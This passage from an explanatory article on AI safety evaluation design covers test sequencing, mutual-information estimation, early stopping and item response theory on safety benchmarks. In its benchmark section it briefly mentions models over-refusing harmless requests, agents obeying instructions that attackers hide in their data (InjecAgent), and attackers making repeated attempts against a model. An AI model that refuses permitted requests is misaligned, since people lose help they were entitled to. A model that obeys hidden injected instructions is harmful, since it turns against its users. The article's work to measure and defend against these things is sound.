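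infomeasure's *Conditional MI*, the documentation of a software package for such calculations, has an example with 15 observations. The plug-in estimate is 0.025 nats, the Miller–Madow correction turns it into −0.109, and a nearest-neighbour method gives −0.214. The comparison is unfair to the nearest-neighbour method, since the data are categories and not continuous scores. But anyone who reported just one of these figures would give a false impression of precision.

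Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the probabilities and revise it using the data. The simplest version adds imaginary models to the table, which pulls the estimate towards the value they would give on their own. Adding half a model to each of the eight cells in the sample lowers the estimate from 0.220 to 0.147 bits, and adding a whole model to each lowers it to 0.114. With 20 models, the choice of prior can matter as much as the test results. Penalised regression, which researchers have fitted to the scores of 192 models, likewise gives up some fit to the data for stability.

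A better prior would use what evaluators know from elsewhere. For example, harmless models that took B but not A can help estimate B's false-positive rate. The sample gives very little information about B's sensitivity, because catching three of four dangerous models is compatible with any value from 19% to 99%. An evaluator willing to assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated could estimate each test's error rates from separate samples and combine them, as the running example does. This needs far less data, but it assumes rather than measures how much the tests' errors overlap, which is often what the evaluator wants to know.

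*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) develops a Bayesian method for a similar case, in which one variable has few values and the other has many. Its estimate depends mainly on how unevenly the target is distributed within categories that contain at least two observations. By that logic, an analyst with 20 models and 20 different scores can't learn how much information the scores carry without assuming that similar scores mean similar things.

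Here are the estimates from the same 20 models:

| Method | Estimated CMI |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.220 bits |
| Miller–Madow correction | 0.147 bits |
| The same, counting only combinations that can contribute | 0.183 bits |
| Shuffling | 0.171 bits |
| Cross-fitting | 0.110 bits |
| Bayesian, half a model added to each cell | 0.147 bits |
| Bayesian, one model added to each cell | 0.114 bits |
| True value | 0.202 bits |

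The plug-in estimate happens to come closest, but it would have been the furthest off if B had been useless. For deciding whether to run a costly test, shuffling is probably the most useful of these methods, because it also shows how easily chance could have produced the result.

### What no method can get around

Some limits apply to every estimator. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed to tell a CMI of zero from one of at least some chosen size. For a fixed number of categories, the bound grows roughly in inverse proportion to that size, as in the calculation above. As the number of categories increases, the bound grows more slowly than the number of samples needed to learn every probability. If A, B and the target each had ten levels, learning every probability would take on the order of 1,000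 samples, but testing whether the CMI is zero would take on the order of 56. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they don't show whether 20 models are enough for a particular pair of tests.

A guaranteed margin of error requires many more models. The simplest bound in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) holds for any probabilities, but an evaluator would need about 265,000 models to use it to estimate the information between two yes-or-no variables to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. The paper also gives tighter bounds that depend on the data, but an evaluator with 20 models has to rely on assumptions.

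A better-known negative result matters less here, because a yes-or-no target never has more than one bit of information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee, for all distributions, that the information is above a figure much larger than the logarithm of the sample size. With 50 samples, the most a method could guarantee is about 18 bits, a severe limit when measuring hundreds of bits in images or text. The paper suggests estimating each entropy separately by its log loss and subtracting, which is the log-loss method again, but warns that the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information.

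### Picking the best of many tests

An evaluator choosing among deep tests will usually compare several and focus on the one with the highest estimate, which adds another bias. Suppose ten useless tests, unrelated to each other, have each been run on the same 20 models. By the large-sample approximation, each test's estimate is 0.072 bits on average, but the highest of the ten estimates is 0.211 bits on average, more than the genuine B provides. The chance that at least one estimate passes the 0.216 mark is 40%.

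The comparison is also unfair when the tests have different numbers of possible results, so *Ranking by Dependence* corrects each candidate's estimate. If expert red-teamers give a grade from one to five instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the formula gives a bias of 0.29 bits for a useless grade, four times that for a useless verdict.

Choosing the candidate test before looking at the results avoids the selection problem. Otherwise, an evaluator can choose the test using half the models and estimate its CMI on the other half, but with 20 models that leaves only 10 for each step. To use all 20, the evaluator can instead repeatedly shuffle the models' true status within each of A's groups, keeping each model's results on the ten tests together, and record the highest of the ten scores after each shuffle. The evaluator then compares the winning test's real score with these highest scores rather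 than with the score of an average useless test.

### Counting related models

The formulas also assume that each model is an independent case. Two versions of a model from the same developer share most of their training data and methods, so a quick test that misses a capability in one will probably miss it in the other. In the extreme case, the 20 models are ten pairs, and the two models in each pair have identical results. The estimates don't change, but they rest on only ten independent cases. A useless B then has a 22% chance of scoring above 0.216 bits, while the evaluator believes the chance is 5%.

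Running B five times on one model reduces the noise in that model's result but doesn't increase the number of models. Shihab and colleagues likewise treat all the answers a model gives to one question as a single outcome in their audits, and count each group of near-duplicate questions once.

With related models, an evaluator should hold out whole families when cross-fitting, so that no predictor is tested on a model from a family it was fitted to. Shuffling should also move results between families, not within them. Both changes deliberately widen the uncertainty. If the 20 models come from four developers, there may be too few separate cases for any estimate, and adding a fifth developer's model will provide more information than adding a sixth version of a model already in the sample.

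### Asking experts instead

A new deep test has no past results, but an evaluator can ask people who understand the test what results they expect and how each result would change their minds.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this at the Forecasting Research Institute on a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of prediction. Each gave a probability of extinction, then described events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The interviewers first asked about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon let participants propose their own years because the fixed ones didn't suit those who expected fast progress in AI. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

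Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The team used these quick judgements, and rankings from colleagues who stood in for the experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk answered random subsets.

For each question, a forecaster gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. These two probabilities, with the forecaster's original probability of extinction, determine how much the forecaster expects to learn. This amount is the mutual information between the event and extinction, calculated from one person's beliefs. The researchers call it "value of information", although it involves no decision and no losses. They divide it by the entropy of the original probability to get the share of the forecaster's uncertainty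 about extinction that the answer to the question would remove.

The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, with a response that experts judged ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. Their second question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would by 2030 be shutting large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The experts also ranked that question first among those for 2030, at 1.3%. The experts' top question overall, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still have no capable AI system with good signs of alignment by 2070. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

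Few people produced these averages. The 3.6% is the average for eight superforecasters, and most of it came from one, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That works out to 25% of this person's uncertainty, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

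The shortlisting was unreliable too. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' rankings ran opposite to the experts' judgements, and the experts gave second place to a question the team had drawn at random from the bottom half. Many forecasters at first contradicted themselves, for example by implying that extinction following the event was more likely than extinction overall. Nobody can yet check whether the answers were right.

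Safety tests are an easier subject because B's result will arrive in months rather than decades. After a negative A, the evaluator could ask each expert how likely B is to be positive, and how likely the model is to be dangerous after each result. An expert who knew the running example's error rates would give a 12.4% chance of a positive B, and a 22.2% chance of danger after a positive B and 0.8% after a negative one. To be consistent, the two probabilities of danger, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the present probability of 3.4%.

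The same answers also give the value of B, which the Institute's measure leaves out. Experts needn't agree closely for this to be useful. If one expert thinks a positive B would raise the probability of danger to 22% and another says 15%, both would switch to extra safeguards at a threshold of 10%, so B has value for both. If a third says 8%, B has no value for that expert, and the evaluator knows which disagreement to look into, which averaging the three into one score would hide.

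### Asking language models

Interviews take time, and the Institute's researchers suggest that language models might do some of the work. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find informative questions. For each of 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, they asked eight models for a smaller question, or "crux", that would be settled within 30 days and would shift beliefs about the main question. They scored each crux by how far the main question's betting price moved between the day before the crux was settled and the day after.

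The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, and using hindsight to pick the moment of the largest price movement would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers didn't correct for making eight comparisons. Still, giving other models the outcomes of Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced their average squared error in predicting the main questions from 0.198 to 0.176.

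The scores depend heavily on wording and timing. For a question about whether thieves would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The first crux scored 0.135 bits because the arrests moved the price. The second scored 0.002 bits because charges followed four days later, when bettors had already taken the news into account. A crux's score also includes any price change caused by other news on the same day.

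A price also shows only what happened, not what would have happened had the answer been different. After a negative A, this method would score a positive B at 0.355 bits and a negative B at 0.022, while B's expected information is 0.063 bits. Dai and colleagues therefore report averages over many cruxes and make no claim about any single one. An evaluator considering one deep test could use a language model to suggest what to look for, but would still need probabilities from people who know the test.

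## Choosing the order of tests and when to stop

An evaluator with several tests to choose from needs a plan: which test comes first, which one follows each result, and when to stop and decide about release. The plans can be compared by their total expected loss, which is the average loss from the release decision plus the average cost of testing. In the running example, from worst to best:

| Plan | Loss from the release decision | Cost of testing | Total |
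|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 6.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| A, then B only if A is positive | 6.2 | 0.52 | 6.72 |
| A, then always B | 5.32 | 1.1 | 6.42 |
| B, then A only if B is negative | 5.32 | 1.08 | 6.40 |
| A only | 6.2 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| A, then B only if A is negative | 5.32 | 0.68 | 6.0 |

(The release losses are 2 higher than the opportunity losses used earlier, because they include the loss of 10 for a dangerous model even with extra safeguards.)

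Three of the plans have the same release loss of 5.32 because they all call for extra safeguards unless both tests are negative. They differ only in how often the developer pays for a test that can no longer change the decision. The best plan runs A first, then runs B only on the 58% of models that test negative on A. Starting with B means paying for B every time to skip A occasionally, which saves only 0.1.

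When a single positive result settles the decision, the test with the higher chance of a positive result per unit of cost should come first. Test A has a 0.42 chance at a cost of 0.1, a ratio of 4.2. Test B has a 0.24 chance at a cost of 1, a ratio of 0.24, so it would come first only if its cost fell below about 0.06.

The best plan also requires the developer to wait for A's result before committing to B. A developer who has to book B before A is finished, and can't cancel, is choosing "A, then always B". At 6.42, that plan is worse than running A alone. Booking B early is better than running A alone if the developer can cancel B after a positive result from A and recover more than about 29% of B's cost.

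### Working backwards from the last decision

With two tests it is easy to list the sensible plans. For more tests there is a general method, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first:

1. Suppose both results are in. Only the choice of safeguards is left. After any positive result, extra safeguards are best and lose 10. After two negatives, standard safeguards lose 0.79.
2. Suppose only A's result is in. After a positive, stopping loses 10 and running B loses 11, because B costs 1 and extra safeguards follow either way, so the developer should stop. After a negative, stopping loses 3.45. Running B costs 1, then loses 10 with a probability of 12.4% and 0.79 otherwise, a total of 2.93, so the developer should run B.
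3. Suppose only B's result is in. After a positive, the developer should stop and lose 10. After a negative, stopping loses 5.26 and running A loses 3.94, so the developer should run A.
4. Before any test, deciding at once loses 10. Starting with A costs 0.1, then loses 10 with a probability of 42% and 2.93 otherwise, a total of 6.0. Starting with B loses 6.40.

Tuisov writes this as a Bellman equation, the standard form for decisions made in sequence. If V is the lowest expected loss still achievable, given the results so far, then

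V = the smaller of (loss from deciding now) and (cost of the best next test + average V after its result)

If a fixed budget replaces the price for each test, the equation is the same except that the evaluator can choose only tests the remaining budget covers.

The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of tests, but a computer can easily handle a small set. Each yes-or-no test is positive, negative or not yet run, so ten tests give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations. Estimating the probabilities is harder. If the ten tests' errors may be related, the evaluator needs 2,047 probabilities, and 20 models are barely enough to estimate the seven needed for tests A and B.

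### Looking only one step ahead

According to Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton's *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, decision analysts usually avoid the full calculation by valuing each test as if it were the last one they would run. In the running example, this shortcut finds the best plan. Test A is worth 3.8 and costs 0.1, so it comes first, and test B is worth more than its cost only after a negative result from A.

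The shortcut fails in the earlier case where releasing a dangerous model with standard safeguards loses 1,000 and the tests have value only as a pair. An evaluator who looks one step ahead runs no tests and accepts a loss of 10. One who looks two steps ahead runs A, then runs B only if A is negative. This plan costs 0.68 on average and is worth 1.08, which lowers the total loss to 9.60. Committing to both tests at the outset would cost 1.1, slightly more than they are worth, so the plan is worthwhile only because the evaluator can stop after a positive A.

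Under a greedy rule, the evaluator runs the test with the most information or value per unit of cost, looks at the result, and chooses again. Tuisov warns that dividing by cost is a heuristic and generally not the best way to account for cost. Suppose there is time for only one more test before release. One candidate is worth 0.5 and costs 0.1, and another is worth 7 and costs 2. The first has a higher ratio of value to cost, 5 against 3.5, but its net gain is only 0.4, compared with 5 for the second.

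A greedy rule's worst-case result depends on whether the tests have diminishing returns. A measure of a set of tests is submodular if adding a test to a small set raises the measure at least as much as adding it to a larger set containing the small one. Average information about Y is submodular when the tests' errors are unrelated given Y. In 1978, George Nemhauser and colleagues proved that if a measure is submodular and extra tests never lower it, choosing a fixed number of tests greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result for that number. If the best five tests would give 0.6 bits, the greedy five give at least about 0.38.

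In *Near-Optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin use submodularity to choose a set of observations guaranteed to have at least 63% of the best possible value, minus a margin that can be made as small as one likes. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Those guarantees apply to a set of tests chosen in advance. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends them to plans in which each choice depends on earlier results. This requires a stricter condition: further results must never raise a test's expected gain, whatever those results are. If this holds and no test has a negative expected gain, the greedy rule again achieves at least 63% of what the best plan with the same number of tests would.

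The condition holds, for example, when every test in a search conclusively rules out some explanations. An evaluator investigating why a model failed a benchmark might check whether it ran out of tokens, refused the task or lacked a tool. Each check eliminates some explanations, and under the greedy rule the evaluator next runs the check expected to eliminate the most.

Noisy safety tests can easily break the condition. In the running example, B gives 0.275 bits before any test but 0.394 after a positive A. Its decision value can also rise, from 8.8 at the start to 9.43 after a positive A when extra safeguards lose 30. These increases are modest, but with strong synergy, as in the exclusive-or example, the greedy rule can fail completely because neither test looks worth running first. Golovin and Krause prove that without their condition, under standard assumptions about computing, there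 are problems for which no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result.

As a precaution, an evaluator can treat tests that obviously belong together, such as a benchmark and an expert review of its transcripts, as one candidate with a combined value and cost. The evaluator can still skip the second test if the first makes it pointless.

Exact planning is possible for some problems. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) gives efficient methods for choosing the best observations in certain probability models, including chains in which each unknown depends directly only on the one before. Successive versions of one AI model might roughly fit this pattern if the question is which versions to test. But the paper also proves that calculating decision value exactly is #P-complete, even when all errors are unrelated given the target, as the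 running example assumes. This means there is probably no general method that stays fast as the number of tests grows, although exact calculation is manageable with two tests, or with ten.

### Learning the rule from data

Where past cases are plentiful, a computer can learn which test to run next. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, built a system called DIME for problems such as medical diagnosis. A "feature" is one piece of information about a case, such as a lab result, and DIME chooses features one at a time:

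1. A first neural network, the predictor, learns to estimate the probability of each answer from whichever features are visible, with zeros in place of the rest. It begins by practising on random selections of features.
2. A second network, the value network, looks at the same visible features and gives a score to each hidden one.
3. During training, the system reveals the feature with the best score, or sometimes a random one so that it also explores other choices.
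4. It measures how much the new feature lowered the predictor's log loss, and trains the value network to predict that improvement.
5. In use, it picks the feature with the highest predicted improvement per unit of cost, and stops when the best ratio falls below a set level.

The fourth step again uses the log-loss method of estimating information, this time applying it to the particular results we already have. Gadgil and colleagues prove that perfectly trained networks would recover the information exactly. They point out that their problem isn't adaptive submodular, so the greedy choice has no guarantee.

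They tested DIME on predicting which emergency patients would need a breathing tube (112 features) and which older people would soon develop dementia (46 features). They also tested it on images, revealing one pixel or patch at a time. On handwritten digits, DIME passed 90% accuracy with about 10 of 784 pixels revealed on average. For the medical tasks, they assigned each feature a burden, using a physician's estimates in one task and the seconds needed to collect the feature in the other. At the same average total burden, DIME predicted substantially better than two earlier methods that also take burden into account.

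They also show that a limit on average spending always allows a plan at least as good as the same limit applied to every case, because the evaluator can spend less on cases where tests won't help and more on cases where they will. The best plan in the running example costs 0.68 on average, but 1.1 for a model that tests negative on A. An institute with a strict cap of 0.68 per model could never run B.

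DIME's stopping rule would nonetheless choose badly for the developer. B gives 0.394 bits per unit of cost after a positive A and 0.063 after a negative one. If the stopping level is between those figures, the rule runs B only after a positive A, for a total loss of 6.72. With a lower level it always runs B, for a loss of 6.42, and with a higher one it never runs B, for a loss of 6.3. No level produces the best plan, because B gives more information after a positive A, when it can't change the decision. Training the value network to predict how much a test reduces the developer's own loss would be a natural remedy, though Gadgil and colleagues didn't try it.

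The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. DIME learns from many past cases with known answers and recorded features, and it relies on new cases resembling them. A hospital could train DIME on its patient records, but an AI institute has no comparable records for whole models.

### Cheap scores with occasional audits

A single evaluation may contain thousands of transcripts, and each one requires the same choice between a cheap and an expensive check. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a company choosing among several set-ups for, say, customer support. A language model scores each conversation for about a cent, and a human audit costs about 20 cents. The aim is to find the best set-up with high confidence and few audits.

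They prove that two shortcuts can fail. Cheap scores alone may never identify the best set-up, however many the company collects, because the language model may score one set-up higher for its style. Auditing only the suspicious cases and averaging the results can give a wrong answer, even with unlimited audits, because those cases aren't typical.

Their remedy for audits of single outputs is to give every case some chance of an audit and to weight each correction by the inverse of that chance. Suppose an automated grader reads 1,000 red-teaming transcripts and flags 100 as harmful. Experts check all 100 and confirm 80. They also check a random tenth of the other 900 and find 4 harmful transcripts, each of which counts as ten. The estimated share of harmful transcripts is (80 + 40)/1,000, or 12%. The grader alone would have given 10%, and a simple average over the audited transcripts would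 have given 84/190, or 44%. At the example prices, this method costs $48, compared with $200 for auditing everything.

Ao and colleagues also show that waiting to see the cheap score before deciding whether to audit can cost less than deciding beforehand, for the same reason that the best plan beats "A, then always B". Costs can fall further if the same human label can be used to score the outputs of several set-ups. Their experiments used synthetic examples and service data, so the savings may differ in size for safety tests.

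The warning about selective audits also applies to whole models. A developer who follows the best plan runs B only after a negative A, so it will never have data on how B performs on models that A flags. Running B on a random tenth of those models would provide this data at an average cost of 0.042 per model. But a developer with 12 new models a year would get one such result only about every two years, so the method suits transcripts much better than models.

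### Spreading tests over levels of danger

In practice capabilities grow by degrees, though we have so far treated a model as either dangerous or safe. An evaluator must therefore decide which levels to build tests for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice by placing danger on a single scale. Tests have a certain sensitivity at each level, and a test aimed above the model's true level always comes out negative. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

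Under these assumptions, the chance of failing to notice that a model has passed a threshold is

P(missed) = exp(−total test sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level)

For a made-up example, take a total sensitivity of 4 to spread over the levels from 5 to 9:

| Where the tests are | Chance of noticing that a model at level 6 has passed 5 | Chance of noticing that a model at level 9 has passed 8 |
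|---|---|---|
| All between 5 and 6 | 98% | 0% |
| All between 8 and 9 | 0% | 98% |
| Evenly from 5 to 9 | 63% | 63% |

Tests close to what current models can do give early warning but go out of date as models improve. Tests for severe dangers detect nothing for a while, but limit how far a model can get past a severe threshold before anyone notices. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend investing in both. Their simulations suggest that competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress can both lead to late detection.

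The model is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that the sensitivities of real tests are hard to estimate. It also leaves out false alarms, although test A flags three in ten safe AI models. It is most useful as a reminder that the best test to run next on today's AI model may be of little use for the AI model that follows it.

### Stopping a single test early

Evaluators usually run each benchmark task a fixed number of times, even after the score is clear. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, free software that stops a run once the score is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method.

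After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default five percentage points. It applies this rule to the repetitions of one task and to a group of tasks, using results from all the tasks to improve the group's estimate. A second rule ends sampling if the interval has stopped shrinking. If neither rule applies, the run continues to its planned end.

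A run of failures can make the estimate look precise before the first success appears. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so the unmultiplied width has to fall below one percentage point.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, a grade from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had 2,000 planned trials, except one that had 1,980. He ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened runs' scores differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Continuous scores needed the fewest trials, between 54 and 142, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

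A test that runs each long task once or twice would save less than one that repeats each task ten times, because it has fewer runs to cut. The settings used public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, none of which tests for a dangerous capability. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

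None of the nine settings triggered the extra caution, so Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the run continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But this experiment used a threshold of 10% for applying the extra caution, and the default is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would probably have been too high to trigger it at the default threshold, so an evaluator looking for rare successes may want to raise the threshold.

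AISI suggests introducing optstop gradually. An evaluator can first apply it to finished runs, then have it report during live runs what it would have saved, and only then allow it to stop runs.

### Precision and decision value

Pilditch distinguishes rules like optstop's, which stop when an estimate is precise enough, from rules that stop when the evidence is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. He prefers the first kind because evaluators often want to describe how well a model performs. A release decision is closer to choosing between two hypotheses, and either kind of rule can stop before the other.

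Suppose a developer treats a quick test as positive if the model succeeds more than 20% of the time. After 16 successes in 20 independent trials, the 97% interval is still more than 30 points wide, so testing continues under a precision rule. But the success rate is almost certainly above 20%, so further trials have no value for this decision. Now suppose a longer run gives an interval from 18.6% to 23.4%. This is narrow enough for optstop to stop, but the rate could still be above or below 20%. More trials are most likely to change the developer's decision in cases like this.

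Rare successes can matter even more. An interval from 0 to just under 1% satisfies the cautious version of the rule, but it includes both 0.05% and 0.5%. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts, and check each one automatically, has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 0.05%, and a 99% chance if it is 0.5%. An evaluator worried about such attackers needs a much narrower interval, and Pilditch allows for tighter settings when the stakes are high.

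A score can also be precise without measuring danger. If A misses dangerous models because its tasks are the wrong ones, running those tasks more often will make the score more precise, but A will still miss those models. In the running example, cutting A's cost by 81% would save 0.08 per model, while skipping B after a positive result on A saves 0.42.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue for stopping rules that fit the purpose of an evaluation, such as ranking models or selecting one. For a release decision, the evaluator can use the same backward calculation as before, treating each batch of trials or each day of work as a separate test. A two-week red-teaming exercise that follows a negative result from A might, by the second day, find enough to raise the probability of danger well above 10%. The remaining days would then be worth paying for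 only if their results could bring the probability back below 10% or help to design the safeguards. Two days without a finding would be weaker evidence, and the team would usually have to carry on.

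## How far safety benchmarks duplicate one another

The running example assumes that the errors of tests A and B are unrelated. An evaluator planning a real sequence has to find out how much the tests overlap. Researchers have begun to study this for quick tests, because many models have been run on the same benchmarks. Their studies report how strongly scores correlate and how well results on a few questions predict the rest, but no one seems to have published the CMI between two safety tests.

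*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It tested up to 192 chat models of very different sizes on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total. Most of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

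### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a statistical method from school and military testing. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and in the two-parameter version it gives each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. Here the test-takers are AI models, and "ability" means the tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards, which is often a refusal. The probability of passing a question is

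P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question's difficulty is the ability at which a model passes it half the time, and its discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If a question has a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above its difficulty passes 88% of the time and one a unit below passes 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which model has the higher ability.

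Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down a model's ability. For one question it is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information a question gives about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with ability. This comes from squaring the change in P per unit of ability, a × P × (1 − P) for a small rise, and dividing by the variance of a pass-or-fail answer, P × (1 − P). Doubling the discrimination therefore quadruples the information. For a given discrimination, information is highest when P is one half. A question that a model passes 99% of the time gives only 4% of that maximum, because the evaluator could have predicted the answer.

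There are thousands of questions here but fewer than 200 models, whereas human exams often have thousands of test-takers. With so few models, a question can separate the stronger ones from the weaker ones perfectly by chance, and its best-fitting discrimination is then infinite. To see how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench.

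The researchers then regularised the fit by adding prior beliefs that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. After this change, the questions kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The remaining loss comes from the same selection bias that makes the best of ten useless tests look informative, so an evaluator should expect the "best" questions to do somewhat worse on new models.

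### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues next took the 134 models with a valid score on every question and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then looked for a smaller number of factors that could account for the differences. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The researchers call the main factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a model that is strict on one is usually strict on the other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a truthfulness factor that is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, form a third factor, contextual harm, which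 correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. The number of factors is uncertain because some statistical criteria favour two, but one is clearly too few.

Averaging the eight benchmarks therefore counts refusal several times and partly cancels it with OR-Bench-Hard. When the researchers reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, 25 random questions reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65. That gain was larger than any they got by choosing questions deliberately instead of at random.

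### Short and adaptive tests

If many questions measure the same thing, an evaluator can ask fewer of them. In an adaptive test, the evaluator starts with a rough guess at the model's ability, asks the question with the most Fisher information at that level, updates the guess, and repeats. This is a greedy rule like the one described earlier, applied to questions instead of whole tests. Adaptive testing leaves out some tasks, whereas AISI's optstop saves money by repeating a task fewer times.

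Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores of models they had kept out of the fitting, which cuts the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. The errors were 18% to 34% smaller than with ten random questions, and the rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 questions, however, random choice did as well as or better than adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

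Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried the method on six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models each. They counted how many adaptive questions it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions needed | Correlation from as many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
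| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings are large on AIR-Bench, but randomly chosen questions did just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench. This is a good reason to try a random subset before building anything more elaborate. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that a question's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. A question that distinguished between last year's models may therefore be unable to distinguish between newer ones.

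A short test can at best reproduce the full benchmark's score, which may not be what the evaluator needs. HarmBench includes 56 questions on chemical and biological harm, but ten questions drawn from it at random would include none of them about 22% of the time. Such a test could rank models well on overall refusal and still fail to detect a model that refuses everything except requests about pathogens.

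### One score, several behaviours

Benchmarks can overlap with one another even when there is variety within a single benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of questions about refusing harmful requests, using the published answers of 81 models. On three, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every question. Running those three sets on a similar model adds little information, because an evaluator can already predict the result.

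Only HarmBench still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. Their best predictions using a single ability had a log loss of 0.322 nats per answer. Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material reduced the loss to 0.258. The first two abilities correlate at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it has memorised the text, which has little to do with its tendency to refuse.

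The single score can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability differed on 13 questions by more than chance would explain. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three abilities, only one such question remained. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from combining different behaviours into one score, though 21 models from one company and 11 from the other are too few to rule out real differences.

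Benchmarks for agents overlap less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions are unsafe, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The models ranked differently on each, as one would expect of tests for different behaviours.

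R-Judge also shows that a high benchmark score can contain no information. Its headline metric combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of records it flags that are actually unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Safety scores and general capability

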